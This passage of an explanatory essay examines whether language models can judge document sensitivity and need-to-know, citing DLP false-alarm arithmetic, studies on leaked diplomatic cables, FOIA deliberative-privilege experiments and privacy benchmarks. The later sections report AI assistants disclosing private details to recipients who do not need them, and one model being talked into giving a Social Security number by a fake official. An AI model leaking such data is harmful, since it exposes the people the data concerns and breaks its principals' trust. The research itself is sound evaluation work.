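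In the "confidential" category, the closest to classified documents, TorchSight scored 100% and the patterns scored 0%. But the patterns were written to match things like card numbers, access keys and Social Security numbers, so they had little chance of finding a military order. The paper gives "TOP SECRET" markings as an example of confidential content. If many of the test documents had such markings, one more pattern would have caught them, and the model may not have had to judge their content.

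The public set can't settle this, because it has no confidential documents. Dobrovolskyi explains that real classified material is by definition unpublished. Only the synthetic set therefore tests this category, and the same person designed the categories, the training data and the test. A model may do well on these documents because it has learned how GPT-4 writes them. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016) warned that success on artificial documents may not carry over to real ones, and used leaked diplomatic cables instead.

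Some of the labels in the test sets were also wrong. Two reviewers relabelled 200 of the documents without seeing the original labels and agreed with each other on 197. They then looked at cases where the model and the original label differed, and decided the label was wrong in 15. With these labels corrected and five ambiguous documents removed, TorchSight scored 90.8% on the remaining 195.

### A million messages

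Most messages a DLP tool scans are harmless, so its alarms are much less reliable than its test scores suggest. Suppose a company's staff send a million messages, of which 1,000 are sensitive. The tool catches 97% of the sensitive messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 970 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if *s* is the share of messages that are sensitive, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of harmless messages that the tool flags, then

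precision = *r* × *s* ÷ (*r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)).

When *s* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *f*. Raising recall from 97% to 100% would add only 30 true alarms. Changing *f* has a much larger effect:

| Harmless messages flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 970 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 970 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 970 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 970 | 100 | 91% |

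Developers of other security software plan for this. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020), a paper on detecting malicious files, explains that they usually pick a target for *f*, such as 0.1%, and move the cut-off until the model meets it. The table overstates how well this approach works because it holds recall at 97%, whereas a stricter cut-off normally lowers recall.

If its error rates stayed the same, TorchSight's precision would fall from over 99% on its synthetic test documents to under 5% on the million messages. Three-quarters of the test documents were unsafe, as were about 743 of the 748 it flagged. On the million messages, it would raise about 991 true alarms and 19,980 false ones. The 2% false-alarm rate comes from only five documents, so the real rate could easily be half or double that. It might be lower on ordinary email, which rarely looks dangerous,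 because the test included safe documents meant to look dangerous.

### What people do with the alarms

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 10,960 alarms in the first example, the work would take about 913 hours. A company that sends a million messages a week would therefore need 23 full-time reviewers. About ten in eleven alarms would be false, so the work of more than 20 of those reviewers would go to harmless messages, and a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would usually be right.

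In September 2015 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits in the United States, extended its DLP tool to files that staff copied to USB sticks and discs. Over the next six months the tool raised 604,178 alarms, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC’s Process for Identifying and Reporting Major Information Security Incidents* (2016). Staff were supposed to review every alarm manually, but one person had to deal with the 389,338 that came from removable media, or more than 2,100 a day including weekends. The security staff gave up on most of these and checked USB alarms only for people who had recently left the agency. They passed 91 alarms on for investigation. Most of the others were never reviewed, so it is unknown how many of them mattered.

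The FDIC's data-loss-prevention tool caught a serious breach. On 23 October 2015 it flagged about 1,200 documents that a former employee had copied to a USB device. The FDIC took more than four weeks to decide that this was a breach, and its chief information officer then judged it not to be major. The inspector general disagreed, and the FDIC told Congress in February 2016. By April it had counted about 71,000 people, banks and other organisations whose information might be involved.

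The best evidence on how many alarms are right comes from a UK telecommunications company's email. *Predicting Likelihood of Legitimate Data Loss in Email DLP* (Faiz, Arshad and colleagues, 2020) covers 8,117 alarms that a working system raised over three months. The company's reviewers had found real data loss in 852 of them, or about 10%. That is close to the 9% in the worked example, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the researchers partly synthesised the data to protect the company.

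They also trained a program to predict which alarms were real from details such as the policy involved, the number of keyword matches and the recipients. They reported accuracy of about 95%, but dismissing every alarm would have scored 90%. One version found only 54% of the real losses in data it hadn't seen. Sorting alarms can put a real loss nearer the top of a reviewer's list, but it can't catch a message that the DLP tool never flagged.

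The people who send the messages also see the false alarms. Tools that look for passwords in code usually let programmers override warnings because so many are wrong, but programmers sometimes override a correct warning and publish the password. GitHub says it tries to reduce false alarms because they cause a loss of trust. It is describing its own product, but the explanation fits what happened at the FDIC.

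False alarms do more harm when a tool blocks messages than when it only logs them. In the worked example, a company that blocked every flagged message would stop about ten harmless ones for each sensitive one. Blocking is worth it only if letting out a sensitive message does more than ten times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. That is easily true of a weapon design, but not of an internal phone list. Companies also face steady pressure to log messages instead of stopping them, because a manager will complain if a contract doesn't reach a customer on time, but nobody notices a leak that didn't happen. Faiz and colleagues describe DLP in its default form as an auditing system that collects records offline.

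The FDIC eventually found a solution that didn't require judging content. From March 2016 it banned copying to removable media without a director's approval, and by late June only 6% of network accounts had permission to copy.

### What better reading could fix

A language model could plausibly catch the reworded lighthouse sentence, recognise that an access key in a tutorial is only an example, and handle new documents that nobody has labelled or fingerprinted. Existing tools fail in these cases because handling them requires understanding the text. The false-alarm rates in the TorchSight test suggest that training a model for the task helps a great deal.

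A language model may be most useful for checking the alarms raised by an older tool. If it checked the 10,960 alarms from the worked example, kept 97% of the true ones and discarded 90% of the false ones, reviewers would get about 941 true alarms and 999 false ones. Nearly half the alarms would then be true, instead of 9%. The gain would be smaller if the same features caused errors in both systems, such as a footer that marks every newsletter confidential. The model also can't recover the 30 sensitive messages that the first tool missed.

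This arrangement would also save time. TorchSight took 4.4 seconds per document, so one copy would need about 51 days to read a million messages, but only about 13 hours to read the ones that raised alarms. The patterns could scan all million in under four minutes. TorchSight reads only the first 6,000 characters of a text file, roughly two pages, so it would miss a secret on page five.

Some false alarms occur even when a tool reads the text correctly. The FDIC counted an alert as false if someone had copied sensitive data for a legitimate business purpose. The tool had judged the content correctly, but the text doesn't show whether the person had a good reason to copy it, which is a question of need-to-know. The FDIC also had no agency-wide standard for which data needed protection. The tool's manager said this had limited efforts to choose good keywords, and a language model would have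 lacked a standard too.

A DLP tool also has to monitor the route by which data leaves. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began installing its system in 2010, and FCW's *IRS spent $1.2 million on unused data security software, auditors say* (2019) reported that only one of its three parts was working nearly a decade later. In 2020 a contractor leaked the tax records of thousands of wealthy people despite the system. By 2023 all three parts were running, and they raised about 445,000 alarms that year. *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2024), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, describes how auditors then tried to send mock taxpayer data out of the agency. The system stopped some attempts, but others succeeded, including some that used methods the IRS had approved for sending data outside. Most of the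 details are blacked out in the report. A language model could help where someone has disguised the data but left it readable, but it can't stop a file that never passes through it or that it can't decrypt.

Staff could also apply for an exception to one of the controls, but they had to justify the need and explain how they would safeguard the data. The IRS approved one application that gave the same generic answer to all four questions on the form, and another that answered the question about safeguards with "Data".

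## Can a model tell from the text how sensitive a document is?

TorchSight's perfect score on "confidential" documents came from synthetic texts, some of which may have carried their own markings. A fairer test would use real documents and the labels officials gave them at the time, with any wording that reveals those labels removed from the text. Researchers have therefore worked with leaked files or files that governments have since released.

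### Leaked cables and leftover markings

In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested six programs on Strategic 16K, a set of 16,000 US diplomatic cables they drew from WikiLeaks' online library. The cables are messages between embassies and the State Department, and each came with the label an official had given it.

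Before testing, the researchers had to deal with *label leakage*, meaning marks left in a test document that give away the answer. If the radar memo kept the (S) in front of its lighthouse paragraph, a program could mark that paragraph correctly without understanding it. The researchers deleted paragraph marks such as (C) and (S), sentences such as "this cable is classified SECRET", and standard notices restricting distribution from the cables. They kept ordinary uses of the same words, for example in a cable about nuclear confidentiality agreements.

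One of the programs only counts words. It gives each word in a cable a value *x*, which is higher if the word is frequent in that cable and rare in the others. It then multiplies each value by a weight *w* that it has learned from labelled examples, and adds up the results:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

probability that the cable is sensitive = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

A word with a positive weight makes the program more likely to label the cable "sensitive", and *b* is a fixed starting value. The program was right 99.0% of the time on the raw cables and 86.3% of the time on the cleaned set. The markings are the most likely cause of most of this drop, though the mix of cables may also have differed between the raw collection and the cleaned sample, which could account for some of it. Earlier studies of the WikiLeaks cables reported scores above 90% without describing any such cleaning,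 so no one can now tell how much of those scores came from reading the markings.

BERT, a small language model from 2018, performed best of the six. It takes account of the words around each word, but it can't follow written instructions, so researchers have to train it on labelled examples.

| Program | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (logistic regression, as above) | 86.3% | 86.4% | 87.3% |
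| Word counts (support vector machine) | 86.4% | 86.7% | 87.2% |
| BERT | 89.1% | 86.7% | 92.2% |

BERT missed about 1,120 of the 8,387 sensitive cables, and the better of the two word counters missed about 1,110. BERT raised fewer false alarms, about 610 compared with about 1,070. Reading words in context helped it recognize harmless cables but not sensitive ones. Zainab and colleagues consider missing a sensitive cable a much worse error than raising a false alarm.

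### What 89% covers

The test was easier than a classifier's actual task. The researchers merged seven labels into two, so no program had to tell Confidential from Secret. They counted "Limited Official Use" as sensitive and "For Official Use Only" as not sensitive, though neither is a classification level under Obama's order. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) had already studied nearly a million declassified cables from the 1970s in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, and their programs could not reliably tell Limited Official Use cables from the rest. The team attributed this to the label, which, unlike Secret and Confidential, had never had a clear definition.

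Slightly more than half of the cables in Strategic 16K are sensitive. BERT wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. If only one cable in twenty were sensitive, the same error rate would lower its precision from 92% to about 36%. The leaked collection also isn't a fair sample of diplomatic traffic. Souza and colleagues noticed that it mentions the Wrangel Islands more often than Russia.

The sensitive cables are also much longer, with a median of 276 words against 64 for the others. Zainab and colleagues report that predicting the label from length alone did substantially worse than any of their six programs, but they give no figure. Length could still have helped a program that also used the words. BERT, for example, received at most 256 word-pieces of each cable, or roughly the first 200 words, and a short cable left much of that space empty.

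Zainab and colleagues call the officials' labels "uniquely reliable" because trained people applied them under formal rules. Auditors who checked such decisions found 10% to 36% of them wrong or doubtful. When BERT's label for a cable differs from the official's, the test always counts BERT's as wrong.

The six programs predicted each cable's label from its resemblance to thousands of others, without a classification guide. None was a large language model of the kind behind a chatbot. The programs might predict labels well and still fail on the lighthouse paragraph, whose only secret is a distance that the reader has to work out.

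### Reading both ends of a cable

In September 2026 the same team published a follow-up, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Because BERT never sees the end of a long cable, the new system reads both the first 256 word-pieces and the last 256. BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, both read the opening, and another small network sets how much weight each one gets for that cable. BERT alone reads the ending. Two components, one for each end, then exchange summaries for up to three rounds, and the system stops early once its confidence is high enough.

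The researchers call these components agents, but the core ones pass lists of numbers to each other and don't reason in words. On the same 16,000 cables, the core system reached 90.7% accuracy, 92.0% recall and 90.5% precision. It missed about 670 sensitive cables, down from about 1,120. BERT could have achieved much of that reduction without a new design. When the researchers trained it to weight each missed sensitive cable 1.6 times as heavily as a false alarm, its recall rose to 90.3% and its precision fell to 89.0%.

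The researchers used a small language model that does reason in words only at the end, to settle disagreements about 289 long cables. With its help, recall reportedly rose 1.5 points to 93.5%. The model changed the outcome for 96 cables, and 90 of those changes were correct. These figures don't quite fit together, because a 1.5-point rise would mean catching about 128 more sensitive cables, so the true gain may be nearer one point. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers used it. When they gave it a few worked examples instead of passages from the disputed cable, it got only 39.7% of disputes right in one version and 11.5% in another, and the more aggressive version was strongly biased towards "sensitive".

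At its ordinary setting, the system got 1,484 cables wrong, usually with high confidence. An agency therefore couldn't let it handle the cables it was confident about and send the rest to a person, as one would want it to do with the radar memo's ferry paragraph. The researchers also say that the ending of a cable is useful partly because cables often close with a "classification justification". If some of those passages survived the cleaning, some of the follow-up's accuracy may have come from a fourth kind of leakage.

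### Released files and larger models

Sariçiçek and Dener (2026), in *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, kept the classification levels separate. They used 9,005 leaked cables with three levels and 24,706 older documents with four levels from the State Department's published history of American foreign relations. Their system, built on DeBERTa, a later and larger descendant of BERT, chose the right level for 96.1% of the leaked cables and 92.1% of the published documents.

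Those are the highest scores in this group of studies, and they probably overstate the system's ability. Sariçiçek and Dener removed more kinds of marking than Zainab and colleagues did, including the lines that name the classifier and the reason. But they replaced each inline marking with a neutral placeholder, so the text still showed where the markings had been. When they checked which words influenced the system, the placeholder was among the three strongest signs of a Confidential cable.

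The results also varied a good deal with chance. The researchers trained the system three times, changing only the random starting point. On the published documents, one run scored 70.8% and another 94.1%, and scores on the data used to check progress during training did not reveal the bad run. Averaging the three runs hid the problem. Most mistakes were between neighbouring levels. Of 66 Secret cables in the test, the averaged system labelled 15 Confidential and none unclassified. Sariçiçek and Dener suggest that the choice between Secret and Confidential often depends on the judgment of the person who classified the document and leaves little trace in the wording.

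They also trained three large language models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on the same task. These scored between 31% and 64%. About 59% of the test cables were unclassified, so always answering "unclassified" would have beaten most of the models' results on that set, and a word-counting system scored 86%. A model that does worse than a constant answer has probably gone wrong in training, so it is hard to accept the researchers' conclusion that such models are structurally unsuited to the task. TorchSight, also a large language model with extra training, sorted documents without such trouble, although its documents were easier.

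*Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a September 2025 technical report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, comes closest to the everyday work of a derivative classifier. Gelbard and Hamilton tested models on declassified government documents from *DISC*, a collection that Bass, Albanese and Zampieri had assembled. Many of these documents are scans full of misread letters. DeBERTa again did best. It found over 70% of the Top Secret documents but gave a lower level to more than one in five. Word-counting programs had similar overall accuracy but missed more of the Top Secret documents, a small and important group. Gelbard and Hamilton warn that they had little training data and that the human labels were uncertain. They recommend letting future models consult the official classification guides, which would make the test much more like a classifier's job.

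### Advice given before a decision

Some grounds for withholding in freedom of information laws give a model a different kind of problem, because they have little to do with subject matter. In the United States, the fifth exemption in FOIA includes the *deliberative process privilege*, which protects the advice officials give each other while making decisions, so that they can speak frankly. The material must be both *predecisional*, meaning written before the agency adopted the policy in question, and *deliberative*, meaning that it gives recommendations, proposals or opinions. Facts don't qualify, and an agency must release any that it can reasonably separate from the advice. The privilege ends when a record is 25 years old.

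The first programs for this sort of review came from Britain, where Graham McDonald and colleagues began training classifiers in 2014 to find material that the UK's freedom of information law exempts because it concerns international relations or personal information. They had 3,801 government documents, which they couldn't share with other researchers because 502 were sensitive. Over the next few years they added grammatical patterns, measures of word meaning and links between the people and places named. McDonald's 2019 thesis reported a balanced accuracy of 0.70, which is the average of the share of sensitive documents caught and the share of harmless documents cleared. Random guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, because a program that labelled every document harmless would have been right about 87% of the time.

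Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, studied the American privilege for internal advice. They needed examples that are now public, so they used the Clinton White House files of two domestic policy lawyers, Cynthia Rice and the future Supreme Court justice Elena Kagan. Baron, an expert in FOIA law, marked about 2,700 paragraphs as privileged or not. A second expert independently marked 447 of them, which provides a measure of how often two competent people agree that the audits of classified documents lack.

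They agreed on 372 paragraphs, or 83%. Two people who each marked paragraphs at random, at the rates these lawyers did, would have agreed on about 50%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.832 − 0.497) ÷ (1 − 0.497) ≈ 0.67

By convention, that is substantial agreement. But in 69 of the 75 disagreements, only the second lawyer would have withheld the paragraph. Scored against Baron's marks, the second lawyer would have a recall of 96% but a precision of only 70%. Many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points for officials about to speak in public, and federal judges have disagreed about whether the privilege covers those. After discussing the differences, Baron moved 58 paragraphs from "release" to "withhold" and two the other way.

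The programs Baron and colleagues tested were mostly word counters. To compare them, they used *F1*, a single score that combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

A program trained and tested on Rice's files scored 0.71. The best one trained on Kagan's files and tested on Rice's scored 0.57. In the other direction, the best score was 0.54, compared with 0.49 for flagging every paragraph. The weights suggest that the scores fell because the programs had partly learned the subjects of the files they were trained on. One program relied on useful words such as "option" and "think", but it also treated "vouchers" as a sign of privileged advice and "radiation" as a sign of its absence, although these were just subjects Kagan had dealt with and had nothing to do with the law.

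The researchers also simplified the task by treating every document as a draft and leaving out a test that Congress added in 2016. Under that test, an agency may withhold a passage only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. To apply it, a reviewer needs information about current events and agency policy that isn't in the paragraph under review.

### Eight ways to ask

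Even without training on Kagan's files, a large language model has some information about the privilege. In a 2023 trial, the model then behind ChatGPT did no better than the older programs, though its explanations seemed helpful. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested newer models on 4,502 sentences from the same two lawyers' files. Experts had marked 1,291 of those sentences as deliberative regardless of context.

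One of these deliberative sentences suggests announcing that the national service programme AmeriCorps will expand "to include a new child-care corps". A sentence from the other group reports that, according to a quick survey, up to 20,000 prisoners may be receiving benefits improperly. In their most successful method for the smaller model, Larooij and Graus told it to work through three steps:

1. Does the sentence concern an issue on which nobody has yet made a final decision?
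2. Does it express an opinion, a recommendation or internal deliberation, as opposed to a fact?
3. In light of the first two answers, is it always deliberative?

The AmeriCorps sentence passes the first step because the announcement is only a possibility, and it passes the second because "could" introduces a suggestion. The sentence about prisoners might pass the first step, since the government had presumably not yet decided what to do about the payments, but it fails the second because it reports a finding. It is easy to mistake for a deliberative sentence because "may" often signals an opinion. Among the sentences that every method sorted correctly, 75% of the deliberative ones contained a verb such as "could", "should" or "might", compared with 17% of the others.

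The smaller model was Qwen3.5 9B, which can run on a single graphics card inside an agency. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model that Google runs on its own computers. Larooij and Graus tested eight ways of asking each model whether a sentence would count as deliberative under the exemption. The simplest used the question alone. Four others added five random examples, five examples that the model had previously got wrong, the three reasoning steps, or the steps together with the examples it had got wrong. In the remaining three, a second copy of the model reviewed the first one's answer and a third settled any disagreement.

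They ranked the methods mainly by recall and by *F2*, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5*PR* ÷ (4*P* + *R*)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labelled sentences | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.714 |
| Qwen, simple question | 0.708 | 0.458 | 0.493 |
| Qwen, five random examples | 0.580 | 0.603 | 0.599 |
| Qwen, five hard examples | 0.646 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
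| Qwen, reasoning steps | 0.542 | 0.746 | 0.694 |
| Qwen, steps and hard examples | 0.542 | 0.800 | 0.731 |
| Qwen, simple question with reviewers | 0.769 | 0.400 | 0.442 |
| Gemini, simple question | 0.554 | 0.808 | 0.740 |
| Gemini, steps and hard examples | 0.558 | 0.760 | 0.709 |

With better instructions, Qwen caught about 1,030 deliberative sentences, up from about 590, but its false alarms rose from about 240 to about 870. The best version of Qwen caught about 116 more deliberative sentences than BERT but also raised about 530 more false alarms. BERT still has the highest F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, at 0.72, compared with 0.66 for Gemini and 0.65 for Qwen.

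The comparison somewhat favors BERT. The researchers who trained it mixed all the sentences together first, so it could be trained on one part of a memo and tested on another. Qwen saw at most five examples, always from other batches of documents. On the batch where the older programs had done worst, the same method gave Qwen a recall of 0.75, compared with 0.57 for BERT. Qwen could therefore be the better choice for an agency whose files look nothing like Kagan's, which is where Baron's programs had failed.

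Having copies of a model check each other's answers was of limited use. Larooij and Graus examined 1,538 cases in which a second copy rejected the first copy's answer and a third agreed with the second. The change was right in 740 of them, slightly less than half.

Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash are small or cheap models, and none of the studies described here tested one of the strongest models of 2026 on this privilege or on real classification labels. A stronger model would very likely do better, particularly at telling an opinion from a hedged fact, but it would still see only the sentence. The experts labelled each sentence without regard to its surroundings, whereas a real reviewer reads the whole memo and may know whether the President had already approved the child-care corps. Lawyers and judges also disagree on questions like talking points, so those questions have no settled answer.

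### Does a model escape officials' incentives?

The uneven penalties that push officials towards secrecy don't affect a model, which has no career to protect and nothing embarrassing to hide. It might therefore apply the written standard more evenly than officials do.

A trained classifier learns from those people's decisions, so it "cannot be more accurate than the intrinsic consistency of the data allows", as Souza and colleagues put it. In the cables they studied, the sender and recipient alone identified 95% of the restricted messages, although a third of the messages flagged were false alarms. Nearly 15% of cables about Middle Eastern countries were Secret, compared with about 2% of those about Latin America. Some of that difference must reflect real danger, since American diplomats were negotiating between Egypt and Israel at the time. But in 1974 the State Department also created special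 designations for messages involving its most senior officials, and those messages stayed highly classified even under President Carter, who had promised an open foreign policy. A program trained on these cables would learn that important people's messages are secret, but it could not separate the effect of danger from the effect of rank.

The database is also missing the text of 22% of the Secret cables, against 6.5% of the least restricted ones. The gaps cluster around some of Henry Kissinger's most controversial actions as Secretary of State. One lost cable, which survived on paper, recorded the 1975 meeting at which he and President Ford accepted Indonesia's plan to conquer East Timor. The National Archives says that the State Department lost some of the data while moving it between systems and that "some telegrams were intentionally deleted". Souza and colleagues don't claim to know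 the motive, but a program trained on the remaining cables would have fewer examples of the ones that officials had most reason to hide.

A program doesn't copy every mistake, however. If one official in fifty mislabels a routine report, the program learns mostly from the other forty-nine. When Souza and colleagues looked at the unclassified cables that their system rated most likely to be classified, they found hundreds with the wrong label in the database. One was a report on Japanese sensitivities about American inspections of nuclear sites, whose own text showed that it had been Confidential. Another was a Secret report on Lebanese ceasefire talks that someone had sent on as unclassified. In these cases the program was more consistent than the officials. But it will copy errors that most officials make in the same direction, and a test that uses the same labels as its answer key will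 score those errors as correct. Many errors are probably of this kind, since auditors have found that officials tend to choose the higher level when in doubt.

Using such a program could strengthen the habit. Souza and colleagues proposed a system that fills in the predicted level automatically and lets the sender change it. They expected its predictions to improve as senders corrected its mistakes. But if senders accepted the predicted levels without thinking, as Pentagon staff did with default email markings, the system would be trained on its own unchecked guesses.

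An agency can get around this by giving a large language model the written rule instead of old decisions. The privilege experiment suggests that such models don't all lean towards secrecy. When asked the simple question, Qwen flagged about 835 sentences to withhold and Gemini about 1,880, while the experts had marked 1,291.

Developers then adjust the result to suit their preference, which so far has usually been to withhold more. Larooij and Graus favoured recall because they think failing to redact something sensitive can do more harm than redacting too much. That is a reasonable view, but their chosen score, F2, rewards recall heavily. A program that flagged all 4,502 sentences without reading them would have an F2 of 0.67, higher than six of the eight Qwen methods and not far below the best. Baron and colleagues observe that human reviewers also put recall well ahead of precision, and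 that this contributes to the long delays in answering requests. A developer who tunes a model to flag anything doubtful makes it as cautious as a fearful official, even though the model has nothing to fear. But courts and agencies are supposed to read FOIA's exemptions narrowly, and under Obama's order significant doubt counts against classifying.

A model can be biased even without a motive, but people can measure and adjust its bias. Zainab and colleagues raised BERT's penalty for missing a sensitive cable from 1 to 1.6, and could then count how many more harmless cables it flagged. Nobody can test an official this way, because that would mean repeating a career with different penalties. But the agency that chooses a model's penalty will face the same blame for leaks as its officials do now, so it has reason to set the penalty high.

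## Can a model tell who needs to know?

A program can predict a cable's label without knowing who will read the cable. Judging whether someone needs to know requires knowing their task, which can change from day to day. On Monday, Baker is repairing the display and needs the radar memo's paragraph about the ferry. After finishing the repair on Wednesday, Baker no longer needs it.

Most of the evidence of who needs to know is outside the memo. It might be in the work order for the repair, the list of people assigned to it, or a phone call in which a manager gave Baker's job to someone else. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) similarly argues that neither a person nor a computer can judge from the words of a private conversation alone what it would be proper to repeat. A model could consult work orders and staff lists, but these go out of date, and there may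 be no record of the phone call.

Nobody seems to have published a collection of need-to-know decisions comparable to the thousands of labelled cables. The closest tests come from privacy research, where researchers examine whether a model shares the right information with the right people.

### Five parts of a disclosure

Most of these tests draw on *contextual integrity*, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It treats privacy as the proper flow of information rather than as secrecy. A patient who describes an illness to a doctor loses no privacy, because the disclosure fits the norms of medicine. Fully describing a flow requires five parameters: the sender, the subject (the person the information is about), the recipient, the type of information, and the *transmission principle* (the condition on which the information is shared). Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025),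 in *Position*, warn that an analysis that omits any of the five is inconclusive.

Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, give the example of someone who has bought something online and receives a request for a home address:

| Parameter | Delivery team asks | Marketing team asks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The buyer | The buyer |
| Subject | The buyer | The buyer |
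| Type of information | Home address | Home address |
| Transmission principle | The retailer may have what it needs to deliver the order | The retailer may have what it needs to deliver the order |
| Recipient | Delivery team | Marketing team |
| Is sharing proper? | Yes | No |

Only the recipient differs between the two columns. The address is equally sensitive in both, so a program that rated its sensitivity would give the same rating each time. The purchase gives the company a real need for the address in both cases, but the marketing team doesn't have to deliver the parcel.

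Ebead and colleagues had language models act out such requests, with one model holding a piece of private information and the other trying to get it. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the holder, it refused in every conversation where neither the situation nor the other person's role called for the information, and it shared the information in every conversation where the rightful recipient needed it. It was more easily misled when a real process required the information but the wrong person was asking.

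In one conversation, a scammer posing as an immigration officer told a woman that the review of her citizenship application required her Social Security number. When she asked for an official way to check who he was, he said that only a secure portal could confirm it, and that the portal required the number too. She eventually gave it to him. Someone who wanted the radar's range could similarly claim to be working on the repair. The claim would fit the facts, since there is a repair. It could be checked against a login and a work order, but not by a model that saw only the messages.

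### Saying what is proper and doing it

A model may know that a disclosure would be wrong and make it anyway. In an early sign of this, GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time on ConfAIde, a test with four levels of difficulty that Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2023. In 2024, Yijia Shao and colleagues published PrivacyLens, which tests a model's stated norms separately from its behaviour. They started with 493 cases drawn from privacy laws and survey answers, and turned each into a short story and then into a record of an assistant partway through a task. A model answered questions about what it would be proper to share, and also wrote the assistant's next action, such as an email.

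The difference is especially clear in *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a later test with the same lead author as ConfAIde. The researchers invented ten people with about 147 personal details each, such as the dose of a medicine or a divorce case number. They paired each person with about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 labelled which details each task required and which would be wrong to share. It answered ten times in each of three roles: someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all the answers agreed.

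They then gave several models the details and asked them to write the messages. GPT-5 disclosed 25% of the details in at least one task where all of its own answers had opposed sharing them. Its messages included only 57% of what the tasks required. Among the messages from GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B, one told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and another told an emergency room about a withheld bonus.

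The 25% is a worst-case figure, because it counts a detail that came out once in dozens of tasks, each attempted five times. If a model has probability *p* of revealing a detail on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

probability that it reveals the detail at least once in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance of a leak per attempt, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. GPT-5's chance of a leak was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one attempt at each task. The cumulative chance matters more for secrets than the chance per attempt, because a single disclosure can do the damage.

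Some of the gap between GPT-5's labels and its messages may arise because the researchers asked it to sort the details when it wrote the labels, but asked only for a complete message that would achieve the purpose when it wrote the messages. More cautious instructions reduced the improper disclosures, but GPT-5 also left out more of the necessary details. An agency might do better by having the model first decide which items a person may have and then write an answer from those alone.

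The test also leaves out the difficult cases. For a typical task, about 56 of the 147 details had no label because GPT-5 gave inconsistent answers or abstained. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) says the missing labels make the results hard to reproduce. The omission would also matter to an agency, because it would want help mainly with doubtful requests.

### Assistants in the office

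*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task closer to an agency's work. In each of 125 invented cases, an employee asks an assistant to write to someone. The assistant searches emails, chats and meeting notes, which contain four items the recipient needs and four the recipient shouldn't get. GPT-5 included 93% of the needed items but leaked at least one item the recipient shouldn't get in 28% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 leaked in 16% of cases, the lowest rate of the nine models, but included 53% of the needed items.

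The models leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates (36% versus 24% for GPT-5). Employees may also be franker with a boss, but under the order, rank alone doesn't give anyone a need to know. A model that shared secrets more freely with generals than with sergeants because of their rank would be misapplying that standard.

Small changes in the request also increased leaks. GPT-5 leaked substantially more when the employee stressed that the task was important and asked it to be thorough. When the employee listed places to look, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled, and GPT-5 shared fewer of the needed items. People who use an access system will often ask it to be thorough without meaning any harm.

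Larger versions of GPT-4.1 were more useful than smaller ones but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models often overlook a sensitive detail in a long transcript and so don't repeat it. If so, their lower leak rate overstates how well they judge what to share.

The newest models appear in a test from October 2026. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, gave assistants 936 tasks in working copies of email, calendar, document and other programs. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asked an assistant running on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate. The assistant found the candidate's background check and included it in the message to the hiring manager, who didn't need it. The assistants' success depended on the framework, the software that connects the model to its tools, as well as on the model:

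| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
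| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than an office should expect. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to make oversharing more likely, and kept only those on which another assistant, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. If that assistant had leaked on one candidate task in twenty, and Claude Opus 5 would have leaked on none of the discarded ones, the 32.5% would fall to about 1.6% of all the candidate tasks. The true figure could be well above that. Still, the table is a better guide to how assistants differ than to how often any of them leaks in ordinary use.

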